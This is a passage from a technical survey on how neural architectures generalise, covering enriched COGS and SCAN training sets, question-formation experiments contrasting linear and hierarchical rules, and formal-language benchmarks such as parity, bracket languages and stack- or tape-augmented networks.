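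A plain Transformer was trained with 12 seeds on a series of enriched COGS training sets. With the original kinds of noun phrase, it scored 1.7% on prepositional phrases in subject position. Adding phrases such as "a dog eating a bone", in both subject and object position, raised this to 16.8%, and adjectives raised it to 26.0%. Relative clauses brought it to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. More verb tenses, which add nothing to noun phrases, made little difference (73.3%). Two invented constructions with nonsense words then raised the score to 92.4%. The enriched sets were larger than the original, but training on a version of the original with 60% more sentences of the old kinds gave no higher score than training on the original itself.

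Wu and colleagues had proposed an alternative explanation, that the network only needs training examples with complex phrases early in the sentence. Moisio and colleagues tested this by adding the "eating a bone" phrases to subjects only. Accuracy stayed at 0.2%, but it rose to 32% when the same phrases were added to both subjects and objects. The network apparently needs examples of one kind of phrase in both roles before it extends the pattern to another kind.

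In SCAN they could control the diversity more tightly. They generated 120 training sets of about equal size with different numbers of invented verbs and constructions, such as "walk avaa left" for LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN, and trained with 14 random seeds on each. Accuracy on a held-out verb or construction rose from 0–3% when training included few similar ones to 60–90% when it included many. The gain was about equal for single verbs and whole constructions, which counts against the view that Transformers are especially weak at learning structure. The results also conflict with a rule of thumb from CFQ that a test is harder the more its combinations differ from those in training, because adding diversity increased both that difference and accuracy.

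The enriched COGS sets do not address the other two structural cases, deeper nesting of clauses and of prepositional phrases. Both require position numbers that never occur in the training outputs, and a Transformer that treats every number as a separate symbol cannot learn them.

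## Choosing between two rules that fit the same sentences: question formation

SCAN and COGS measure how close a network comes to one intended rule. Another kind of experiment trains a network on sentences that fit two rules equally well, then tests it on sentences where the rules disagree. The usual task is to turn an English statement into a yes/no question.

Children seem to hear very few sentences that distinguish the right rule from the wrong one, yet they learn the right one. Noam Chomsky concluded from this that people are born with a preference for rules about sentence structure, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Some linguists dispute that such sentences are so rare. Researchers know whether an artificial network has seen them, because they write its training set.

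### Two ways to form a question

"The newts do smile" becomes a question when the auxiliary verb "do" moves to the front. The sentence "the newts do amuse the yaks that don't sleep" has two auxiliaries, and two different rules produce the correct question, "do the newts amuse the yaks that don't sleep?":

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.
- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

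The rules disagree on "the newts that don't sleep do smile". The linear rule moves the first auxiliary from the left, "don't", to the front and produces "don't the newts that sleep do smile?" The hierarchical rule moves the main auxiliary, which requires grouping the words into phrases. The subject is the whole phrase "the newts that don't sleep", so the main auxiliary is the "do" that follows it, and the result is "do the newts that don't sleep smile?"

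McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, turned this into a dataset with a vocabulary of 68 words. A marker at the end of each input shows whether the network should copy the sentence or turn it into a question. In the training questions, the subject never contains a relative clause such as "that don't sleep". The training data also includes sentences with such subjects, but only as sentences to copy.

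McCoy and colleagues scored only the first word of each test question because most networks made small errors in the rest. That word was nearly always one of the sentence's two auxiliaries, so a low score means the network followed the linear rule.

### Recurrent units, attention and trees

McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent encoder-decoder networks with three types of recurrent unit (the simple RNN, the GRU and the LSTM). They combined each unit with no attention, content-based attention, or location-based attention, which weights input positions without using their content. They trained each of the nine combinations with 100 random seeds.

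The simple RNN without attention failed even on ordinary test sentences. Of the other eight models, only the GRU with location-based attention and the simple RNN with content-based attention mostly moved the main auxiliary. Giving either model the other kind of attention reversed its preference. Results also depended heavily on the random seed, with first-word accuracy for the simple RNN with content-based attention ranging from 17% to 90%.

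The LSTM moved the first auxiliary with every kind of attention. One reason may be its unbounded memory cell, which lets it count words and so keep track of their positions, as the linear rule requires. When McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's cell, it moved the main auxiliary more often, and when they removed the bounds from the GRU, it moved the main auxiliary less often.

They also tested networks designed around sentence structure. The ON-LSTM limits how its memory cell changes so that it can form its own rough tree of phrases. It copied or transformed 93% of ordinary test sentences correctly, but its first-word accuracy on the critical questions was 5%. A second network follows the correct parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases. Its encoder combines the words of each phrase into one vector, then combines the phrases, and its decoder does the reverse. This network moved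 the main auxiliary and got 69% of the critical questions entirely right, while every other network got close to 0% entirely right.

The tree network also had more information than the others because it was given the parse. Two controls address this. A sequential GRU given the same parse as brackets in its input and output stayed below 50% on the first word. A tree network with wrong trees, in which each word joins everything to its right, did not generalise by the hierarchical rule either. The gain therefore required both the correct parse and a network whose computation followed it. The trees still allowed the linear rule, which the same design learned perfectly when the training data supported only that rule.

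A preference for the main auxiliary might also come from a quirk of the task, so McCoy and colleagues added tense reinflection, which turns "the newt by the yaks smiled" into "the newt by the yaks smiles". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, which would give "smile". All the sequential networks followed the linear rule, including the two that had moved the main auxiliary in question formation. Only the network with correct trees followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks.

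### A third candidate rule

Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested this choice with only four training strings. Each has the same letter four times on both sides of a middle letter, and the output is the middle letter, so aaaabaaaa gives b. A network could learn the linear rule, which returns the fifth letter, or the hierarchical rule, which returns the middle letter. They call the second rule hierarchical because the string is nested around the middle letter. Their test strings had two to six letters on each side.

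As well as counting the runs that matched a rule on every test string, Kharitonov and Chaabouni measured description length. They label the test inputs according to one candidate rule and ask how many units of information it would take to transmit those labels with the help of the network:

$$L = c - \sum_{t=2}^{k} \log p_{t-1}(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Here $p_{t-1}$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label after training on everything sent so far, starting with the original training examples. The constant $c$ is the same for all rules. A label to which the network gives a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01 units to the description, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. After each batch the network trains again with the new labels included. A rule therefore gets a short description if the network already follows it or picks it up quickly. Description length reveals preferences that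 a count of perfect runs misses. The LSTM without attention returned the middle letter throughout in only 5% of runs, but that rule's description was half as long as the linear rule's.

By both measures, Transformers and LSTMs leaned towards the middle letter and convolutional networks towards the fifth. The LSTMs' preference conflicts with their linear choices in question formation. Kharitonov and Chaabouni suggest dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, as an explanation. In their experiments, low dropout rates moved networks towards the linear rule. They used a rate of 50%, while McCoy and colleagues used 10%. The tasks differ in many other ways, so dropout may not be the whole explanation.

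Wilson and Frank (2023), in *Inductive Bias Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, noticed a third rule that fits the four training strings, which is to return the rarest letter. On all of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's test strings the rarest letter is also the middle one. Description length could not have separated these two rules either, since both put the same labels on every string. Wilson and Frank added strings with the odd letter off centre:

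| String | Middle letter | Fifth letter | Rarest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaabaaaa (training) | b | b | b |
| aabaa | b | a | b |
| abaaa | a | a | b |

They trained the same networks with the same settings, again with 100 seeds. The next table gives the percentage of runs that followed a rule on every test string.

| Network | Middle letter, original test | Fifth letter, original test | Middle letter, wider test | Fifth letter, wider test | Rarest letter, wider test |
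|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79 |
| LSTM with attention | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM without attention | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolutional network | 0 | 100 | 0 | 84 | 0 |

The Transformer appeared to prefer hierarchy but actually preferred counting. The result for convolutional networks still held. LSTMs followed no rule consistently, but they favoured the middle letter over the fifth where the two differed.

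Wilson and Frank then tried to make models more likely to learn the hierarchical rule. They trained on 40 strings of different lengths, which rules out "return the fifth letter", and the Transformer counted in all 100 runs. When shorter strings were more common, as they are when a recursive grammar generates the data, LSTMs and convolutional networks shifted towards returning the middle letter, but the Transformer still counted in 95% of runs. Adding brackets to mark the nesting weakened its bias towards counting but did not reverse it.

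Researchers can use an agreement score to compare only the rules they thought of, and only on test inputs for which those rules give different outputs. In question formation, a network that puts the right auxiliary first may still not follow the rest of the hierarchical rule.

A related design tests whether networks follow one part of a rule when the prompt has broken another. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, trained networks on strings such as aaabbb, where the numbers of a's and b's are equal and all the a's come first. A prompt such as bbaab breaks the rule about order, but adding one more a would make the numbers equal. No architecture did best overall across six artificial languages. Transformers led on the four more complex languages, but LSTMs did better on the two simplest, where the number of a's must be even. In one of those two,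 LSTMs produced an even number of a's after 86% of the rule-breaking prompts and Transformers after 45%, which is below the chance level of 50%.

### Longer training and different training targets

Studies from 2021 and 2022 had found that Transformers trained from scratch also learned the linear rule in question formation. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that these studies, like the first experiments on COGS, had stopped training too early. They trained Transformers for 300,000 steps with ten seeds at each of five depths. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was soon almost perfect, while average accuracy on the critical questions was still below 40%. With the best depth, that average later rose to around 80%, and several runs came close to 100%. Such late improvement is known as grokking.

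Networks with a moderate number of layers succeeded in most runs, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely did. The networks that generalised best were those whose internal calculations a tree could approximate most closely. A plain Transformer can thus learn a tree-like calculation even though its design does not require one.

Long training is not enough, though. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, trained Transformers for the same 300,000 steps with five kinds of training target. In language modelling, the network predicts every word of the statement and then of the question. In the sequence-to-sequence training that McCoy and colleagues had used, only errors in the output count. Only language modelling led to the hierarchical rule on all five tasks, with an average of about 75% on English question formation over five seeds. A Transformer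 with the same design, trained without a penalty for errors in the input sentence, reached 60% at best after a search over network sizes.

GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling and the linear rule with sequence-to-sequence training. Some of the behaviour attributed to recurrent networks in earlier experiments therefore came from the training objective.

Ahuja and colleagues explain this by simplicity. Moving the first auxiliary is a simple rule, but a network that predicts whole sentences must also capture how their words depend on one another, and a grammar with phrases may do that more compactly than one without. They scored grammars of both kinds for size and for fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the grammar with phrases scored better, and did not in a case where it scored worse.

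The two rules can also coexist inside one network. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained Transformer that got 30% of the critical questions right and switched off different sets of attention heads. One of the resulting subnetworks got 100% of the questions right, and another got 0%. Adding 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule removed the kind of subnetwork that got 0%.

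Which rule the Transformer learns depends largely on the copied sentences. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept all the training questions and changed only the copying examples. When none of these had a relative clause inside the subject, the Transformer did not learn the hierarchical rule with any of the 50 seeds. When all of them had one, it strongly favoured that rule. In "the newts that don't sleep do smile", the words next to "do" don't show whether the verb should be singular or plural, so a network predicts it better if it keeps track of the subject. The questions fit both rules, but the training set contains indirect evidence for the hierarchical rule, and a network trained as a language model has to use it.

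When the two kinds of copied sentence were mixed, some runs swung between the rules throughout training. Stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%, so an average over seeds can be a result that hardly any run produced.

DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, scored the whole question as well as its first word. Their plain Transformer more often put the main auxiliary first, but its complete outputs agreed more with the linear rule. They then replaced one attention layer with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. One version, which can track several possible parses of a sentence at once, produced the complete hierarchical output 32% of the time, whereas earlier networks without parse trees typically scored 0%. All the networks had about 200,000 weights, so size does not explain the gain. On tense reinflection,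 even the best of them tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun.

### Passing a bias on

A network can also acquire another architecture's preference through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the probabilities that a trained teacher assigns to each answer. Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema (2020), in *Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation*, used LSTMs to teach Transformers whether a verb should be singular or plural. The difficult sentences contain "attractors", nouns between subject and verb that differ from the subject in number, like "yaks" in "the newt by the yaks".

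The recurrent bias can be divided into three parts: reading the words in order, compressing everything read so far into a limited memory, and applying the same function repeatedly. Two modified Transformers have some of these properties. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs. The last column is the average across sentences grouped by number of attractors, which gives the difficult sentences more weight.

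| Network | Trained on the correct answers | Trained by an LSTM teacher | Trained on the correct answers, averaged over attractor groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 95.4 | 96.0 | 71.7 |
| Transformer that sees only earlier words | 96.4 | 97.2 | 74.2 |
| The same with shared layers | 96.9 | 97.5 | 80.6 |
| LSTM | 97.7 | 97.6 | 92.8 |

Accuracy rose with each added property, and the LSTM teacher improved all three Transformers. The largest increase, from 80.6% to 92.8%, cannot be attributed to the limited memory alone, because an LSTM differs from a Transformer in other ways.

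The benefits were less consistent when the networks were trained as language models. With an LSTM teacher, the larger Transformer rose from 91.9% to 93.0% on the attractor measure, but the smaller one fell from 92.6% to 92.0%. The original gap was also smaller with this training, at about two points, with the LSTM at 94.0%. The test sentences came from the same source as the training sentences, so the scores measure how well each network learns from about 121,000 examples, not which of two equally good rules it prefers.

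Pretraining on large amounts of text is one of the few conditions under which earlier studies had found hierarchical generalisation, according to DuSell and Cotterell. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) studied how much text this takes. They trained Transformers and LSTMs on 10 to 100 million words of mostly transcribed speech and simple writing, roughly what children encounter, and tested them on question formation and three other phenomena for which children have little direct evidence. The networks did better than chance after only 10 million words, but they improved more slowly than children as the amount of text grew. Three biases added to the networks improved their grammar in general but did not consistently help on these four phenomena.

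A hierarchical preference learned from one language carries over only weakly to another. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained Transformers on 50 million tokens of English, German, Russian or Japanese, with or without sentences that have nouns between subject and verb and deep nesting. They then trained all the networks on English without such sentences. On a test of English verb agreement, where guessing gives 50%, including these sentences in pretraining raised accuracy from 56.0% to 61.5% when the pretraining language was English, from 52.8% to 54.5% when it was German, and by about one point or less when it was Russian or Japanese. On a smaller test with naturally occurring sentences, including them in the German pretraining text lowered the score by 2.5 points.

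Much of the transfer seems to come from shared vocabulary. When Yamaguchi and colleagues used English for both stages but gave every word piece a different code in the second stage, the benefit disappeared.

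## Recognising formal languages: parity, brackets and copying

Question formation and the nested clauses of COGS both require a network to keep track of unfinished phrases. For artificial languages, the theory of computation gives the exact amount of memory such a task needs. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of zeros and ones with an odd number of ones. A machine recognises the language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

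### The memory that each kind of language needs

Chomsky sorted formal languages in 1956 by the kind of grammar that generates them. The levels of this Chomsky hierarchy also correspond to kinds of memory:

| Level | Memory a machine needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Strings with an odd number of ones |
| Context-free | States and a stack, where only the item stored last is accessible | Palindromes, such as 0110 |
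| Context-sensitive | States and a tape of limited length, where every item is accessible | A string followed by its copy, such as 0101 |
| Recursively enumerable | States and an unlimited tape | Descriptions of programs that eventually stop |

Every language in one row also belongs to the rows below it. To check the palindrome 0110, a machine can push 0 and then 1 onto a stack, then compare the second half with the symbols as they come off, 1 and then 0. This fails for the copied string 0101. Its second half begins with 0, which is underneath the 1 on the stack, so copying needs a tape.

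Bracket languages can fall on different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. For strings of round brackets, a machine only has to count how many are open. If there are square brackets as well, it must track which kind was opened last, which takes a stack. With a maximum nesting depth, a fixed number of states is enough and the language is regular. A machine with a few counters can also recognise some context-sensitive languages, such as the strings like aaabbbccc that have equal numbers of each letter.

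### Fifteen tasks from the hierarchy

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether these levels predict which networks stay correct on longer inputs. They trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. In each task, the network must write an output string rather than accept or reject the input. In string reversal, for example, it reads 011 and writes 110. A task's level is that of the simplest machine that can solve it.

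Delétang and colleagues trained on inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on inputs of 41 to 500. The score is the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test inputs, and they report the best run from ten seeds and several settings. They counted a score of 90% or more as success. Guessing gives 50% on most tasks and 20% on the arithmetic tasks and sorting.

Besides the simple RNN, the LSTM and the Transformer, they tested two RNNs with added memory, one using a stack and the other a tape. The Transformer saw the whole input at once, and its score is the best from five ways of handling positions, one of which was to use no positional encoding. The table shows results for nine of the tasks.

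| Level | Task | RNN | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | Even Pairs | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Regular | Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets | 100 | 100 | 24.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | String reversal | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Context-free | Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
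| Context-sensitive | String duplication | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive | Binary addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Context-sensitive | Binary multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Context-sensitive | Bucket sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Most of the table follows the hierarchy. The simple RNN solves only the regular tasks, a network with a stack also solves reversal and brackets, and one with a tape also solves duplication and addition. No network solves binary multiplication, probably because it takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the input length, while these networks take a number proportional to the length.

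Results on bucket sort, in which the network sorts a string of symbols from a five-letter alphabet, do not follow the hierarchy. The task is context-sensitive, but a network can solve it by counting how often each symbol occurs. The LSTM can use its unbounded memory cells as counters, whereas the RNN's bounded states saturate, and its 27.9% accuracy is not far above guessing. The Transformer also does well. The order of the input does not affect the answer, and attention can take in all copies of a symbol in one step.

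Delétang and colleagues also looked inside some of the trained networks. On parity, the RNN's states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running answer and the last symbol read. On reversal, the Stack-RNN pushed symbols onto its stack until the input ended, then popped them. These networks had evidently learned the intended algorithms, although small numerical errors slightly lowered accuracy on longer inputs in some tasks.

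They suspected that the Transformer failed because of its positional encodings, whose values at position 150 did not occur in training. On string reversal, the Transformer's first-layer outputs looked similar for inputs of length 40 and 50 but completely different for length 150. But positional encodings cannot fully explain the failure on parity, where order is irrelevant and a Transformer without them also failed.

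### Why parity is hard for a Transformer

An RNN needs only two situations for parity, "even so far" and "odd so far", and each one in the input switches between them. With the update rule of a simple RNN and the rectifier, two numbers are enough:

$$u_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_{t-1} + v_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - u_{t-1} - v_{t-1})$$

Both start at 0. Their sum is 1 after an odd number of ones and 0 after an even number, so for the input 1, 1, 0, 1 it takes the values 1, 0, 0, 1. Because the sum is always 0 or 1, however long the string is, a network that has learned the four possible steps, one for each combination of sum and input symbol, has learned the whole task.

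A self-attention layer that gives every position the same weight computes the fraction of 1s in a string. Each additional 1 raises this fraction by 0.025 on strings of length 40, but by only 0.002 on strings of length 500. To compute parity, the feed-forward network that follows must change its answer at each of these steps. At length 500 it must therefore distinguish much finer differences than at length 40, and change its answer 500 times instead of 40.

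The fraction of ones also cannot determine parity by itself when length varies. A string of length 40 with 20 ones and a string of length 42 with 21 ones both give 0.5, but the first answer is "even" and the second is "odd". A network could multiply the fraction by the length to recover the count, but it would then have to classify counts larger than any it saw in training.

This does not make parity impossible for a Transformer. David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed one by hand in 2022 that solves it at any length, and found that training could not reach such a solution in practice. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap by the average sensitivity of a task. For a yes/no function $f$ of $n$ bits, this is the number of single-bit changes that alter the answer, averaged over all inputs:

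$$as_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \#\{\, i : f(x^{\oplus i}) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so the average sensitivity of parity equals the length. The average sensitivity of "are most of the bits ones?" grows with the square root of the length, from about 5 at length 40 to about 18 at length 500, because a single flip changes the answer only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. The average sensitivity of "is the first bit a one?" is always 1.

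In a Transformer, a single bit among $n$ typically contributes an amount of size $1/n$ to the average. For every bit to change the answer, the network has to magnify these contributions, and more so for longer inputs. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides each vector by the spread of its entries, which makes tiny differences large when the entries are almost equal. However, it also magnifies the effect of any small error in the weights.

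Hahn and Rofin prove that if the weights of a sufficiently wide Transformer with yes/no outputs change by a tiny random amount, its answers on very long inputs change by at least about

$$\frac{as_n(f)}{n}$$

measured as the average squared difference between outputs of −1 and 1. For parity this ratio is 1 at every length. For the majority task it is 0.04 at length 500 and approaches zero, so the theorem sets no obstacle there. Even if a set of weights solves parity at all lengths, the slightest deviation from it leads to errors once the input is long enough. Training, which only ever comes close to a solution, is therefore very unlikely to generalise.

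Their experiments agree with this on short strings. They trained Transformers on strings of length 4 to 30, with ten initialisations per length, and measured how much small random changes to the weights affected the outputs. The effect grew steadily with length for parity. For the majority, first-bit and mean tasks, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew.

The theory also describes an inductive bias in the strict sense. Hahn and Rofin trained Transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of length 10, labelled by a random function, and then used them to label the rest. The resulting functions had lower average sensitivity than the original ones, and the fewer the training examples, the lower it was. Earlier work had found the same bias towards low sensitivity in untrained Transformers, where it was stronger than in recurrent networks.

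Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty. If a Transformer outputs the running parity after each symbol, each new output depends on only two bits, the previous output and the next input symbol. Hahn and Rofin found little sensitivity to small weight changes in this setting, even at lengths around 300. Consistent with this, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a Transformer learns parity from fewer examples when it writes out the running totals.

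The proofs concern very long inputs and Transformers that see the whole input, and they describe the solutions rather than how training reaches them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that the theory also covers only yes/no functions of uniformly random bits. Within these limits, the theory also applies beyond parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that sensitivity also grows in proportion to length for multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two nodes of a graph.

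Another explanation is based on the limited precision of real computers. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, Li and Cotterell (2025) prove that Transformers with fixed precision, no positional encoding and attention only to earlier symbols recognise exactly the languages that a finite-state machine can recognise without returning to a state it has left. These networks can therefore recognise strings that begin with "a", because the machine stays in one state after the first symbol. They cannot recognise strings that end with "a", or parity, because the machine must switch back and forth between states. The result tightens an earlier upper limit given by the counting-based programming language C-RASP.

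They then trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500, with five seeds and three learning rates. The best Transformer reached 100% on "begins with a", 64.8% on "ends with a" and 52.1% on parity, while the best LSTM reached 100% on all three. So this kind of Transformer can neither represent parity nor learn it. Positional encodings or higher precision can change what a Transformer can represent, but in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues, none of five positional encodings helped Transformers learn parity.

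### Recurrence in the shape of a tree

The RNN's advantage on parity could come from reading the symbols in order or, more generally, from applying the same rule as often as the input requires. Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026), in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*, separate these two explanations with a network that merges neighbouring symbols in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, until a single vector is left. It uses the same weights in every round. A string of 8 symbols takes 3 rounds, one of 40 takes 6 and one of 500 takes 9.

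This works for parity because the order of merging does not matter, since two odd parts make an even whole wherever the string is divided. The starting weights are chosen to make the merging rule close to a sum, so grouping has little effect on the result.

The models were trained on 21 regular tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on lengths 41 to 500. Under identical training conditions and averaged over three seeds, the tree-shaped network, the RNN and the LSTM all scored 100% on parity, while Transformers with two different positional encodings scored 49.9%. The tree-shaped network's score shows that a model can generalise on parity without reading the string in order. Some forms of recurrence are not enough, since Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design that allows parallel training, scored only 53.4%.

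Transformers that track a running state within the training range seem to use a similar shortcut. Ebrahimi and colleagues discuss earlier research that found mechanisms resembling this pairwise merging. An ordinary Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot carry out the extra rounds of merging that longer strings require.

The tree-shaped network scored 100% on 18 of the 21 tasks. The other three are bracket languages with one kind of bracket and a maximum depth of 6, 8 or 12, on which it scored 98.5%, 98.1% and 96.0%. Longer training strings raised all three scores to at least 99.9%. The errors apparently arose because training strings of up to 40 symbols contain too few of the combinations that occur at great depth. With these short training strings, a Transformer trained with randomised positions scored highest at depth 12 (98.7%), while the LSTM scored 82.1%.

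The simple RNN has trouble remembering early symbols. On a task where only the first of four possible symbols determines the answer, it averaged 61.4% and the LSTM 100%. On Even Pairs, which amounts to checking whether the first and last symbols of a string are equal, the RNN averaged 77.4%, although its best run in Delétang and colleagues' experiment had a perfect score.

### Recognition instead of translation: FLaRe

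The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that Delétang and colleagues instead tested functions from strings to strings, for which the corresponding hierarchy is much less well understood. Their benchmark, FLaRe, turns most of the same tasks into yes/no questions. In binary addition, for example, the network receives a complete sum and must classify it as correct or incorrect. FLaRe covers 18 languages. The Transformers, RNNs and LSTMs tested on it all have five layers and about 64,000 weights.

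Recognition requires negative examples, which are strings outside the language, but random strings are often too easy to reject. Only half of the negative examples are therefore random. The other half are correct strings with a few symbols, usually one or two, inserted, deleted or replaced. Each training set has 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings have up to 500.

Butoi and colleagues ran two sets of experiments with different validation data, which they used to decide when to stop training and which version of a network to keep. In the test of inductive bias, the validation strings also have at most 40 symbols, so nothing in the data shows how to treat longer ones. The score is the mean over ten runs. In the test of expressivity, the validation strings have up to 80 symbols, and the score is the best of 40 runs with four kinds of training target. The table shows accuracy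 in percent for six of the languages.

| Language | Transformer, bias | RNN, bias | LSTM, bias | Transformer, expressivity | RNN, expressivity | LSTM, expressivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 56 | 71 | 90 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Even Pairs | 99 | 60 | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First symbol is a one | 98 | 80 | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority are ones | 97 | 90 | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
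| Two kinds of brackets, depth up to 3 | 70 | 95 | 91 | 82 | 100 | 98 |
| A string, a marker and its copy | 63 | 76 | 69 | 86 | 95 | 95 |

Parity again separates the architectures, but the recurrent networks no longer learn it reliably. The RNN averaged 71% accuracy with a standard deviation of 24 points, and the LSTM averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 20, so some runs failed while others were perfect. A single label at the end of a string gives little guidance for training. Adding more targets did not generally solve this, and training the LSTM as a language model to predict each next symbol lowered its accuracy on parity.

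On Even Pairs, the ranking is the reverse of the one Delétang and colleagues found. The Transformer is almost perfect, and the RNN does well only if it also learns which symbols may come next. Even Pairs has low sensitivity, as do the first-symbol and majority tasks, the only other two on which the Transformer led in the test of inductive bias. Transformers' results on Even Pairs vary a lot between experiments. Pert and colleagues' averages were 61% with one positional encoding and 92% with the other. On parity, the Transformer never exceeded 60% in any of these studies, whatever the encoding or task format.

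FLaRe's Transformer used only sinusoidal encodings, which represent absolute positions, whereas Delétang and colleagues tried five types of encoding and kept the best for each task. FLaRe's scores may therefore underestimate Transformers on tasks where positions matter, such as copying. The expressivity test has a similar limitation. A perfect score proves that suitable weights exist, but the 60% on parity shows only that training found none in 40 runs.

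The higher scores in the lower part of the hierarchy also need careful interpretation. Majority was the only context-free or context-sensitive language that any network learned perfectly, and a network can reject many negative examples for their form alone, for instance because the marker is missing or the two halves differ in length. In binary addition, the RNN and LSTM erred only on strings with the correct form and a wrong sum. The 95% on copying is therefore weak evidence that these networks compare the two halves.

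The change of format affected other results. The LSTM was nearly perfect at sorting in Delétang and colleagues' experiment, but its best run at recognising sorted strings reached only 83%, behind the RNN with 96% and the Transformer with 88%. Butoi and colleagues found this surprising because an LSTM can count. They suggest that their RNN did better than before because they used several layers, dropout and a different activation function. Design choices other than the type of architecture can therefore change a ranking.

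### Adding a stack or a tape

A stack in an ordinary program either stores an item or removes one. Training cannot gradually adjust such an all-or-nothing choice, so the Stack-RNN mixes the possible actions. At each step, the network computes three weights that add up to 1, $a^{push}$, $a^{pop}$ and $a^{noop}$, where the last leaves the stack unchanged. If $s_0$ is the top item, $s_1$ the one below and $h$ the new vector, the new top is

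$$s_0' = a^{push} h + a^{pop} s_1 + a^{noop} s_0$$

and the other items shift in the same proportions. When one weight is close to 1, this behaves like an ordinary stack. In arithmetic with brackets, the trained Stack-RNN stored its intermediate result whenever a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed.

The Tape-RNN mixes five actions in a similar way: write and stay, write and move left, write and move right, jump left, and jump right. In string duplication, it wrote the input onto the tape, added a second copy by mixing a jump with a write, moved back to the beginning and read out the doubled string. It could do so partly because the input included blank steps for computation before the answer was due, and because a single jump covered the whole input. The designers had thus supplied the operations that copying needs, and the network had to learn when to use them. The tape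 also has drawbacks, as the Tape-RNN scored lower on bucket sort than the plain LSTM, which had no external memory.

A stack can also replace attention in some layers of a Transformer. In Brian DuSell and David Chiang's design, which DuSell and Cotterell used for question formation, the stack starts empty. At each position in turn, the layer chooses an action and outputs what it reads from the stack. This brings recurrence over positions back into the Transformer. A Transformer with this layer reached 100% on string reversal but only 30% on arithmetic with brackets.

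*STACKTRANS* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves attention unchanged and puts stacks between the layers. The next table compares its results with those of Delétang and colleagues, whose range of training and test lengths it adopts. Both papers report the best of ten runs, in percent. In the "missing duplicate" task, the input is a string written twice with one symbol blanked out, and the network has to supply the missing symbol.

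| Task | Transformer (Zhang) | STACKTRANS (Zhang) | Stack-RNN (Zhang) | Stack-RNN (Delétang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| String reversal | 55 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5, with brackets | 30 | 60 | 42 | 96.1 |
| Missing duplicate | 53 | 100 | 67 | 55.2 |
| Binary addition | 48 | 48 | 51 | 52.7 |

The gains over the plain Transformer are large but hard to attribute to the stack. To keep training parallel, Zhang and colleagues give each symbol its own stack, which is passed from layer to layer and not along the string. With five layers, each stack can hold at most five items, so the perfect score on reversal cannot come from storing a string of 500 symbols and taking it off again. The results also do not follow the Chomsky hierarchy, since the network solves missing duplicate, which is context-sensitive, but fails on bracket arithmetic, for which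 a stack is enough.

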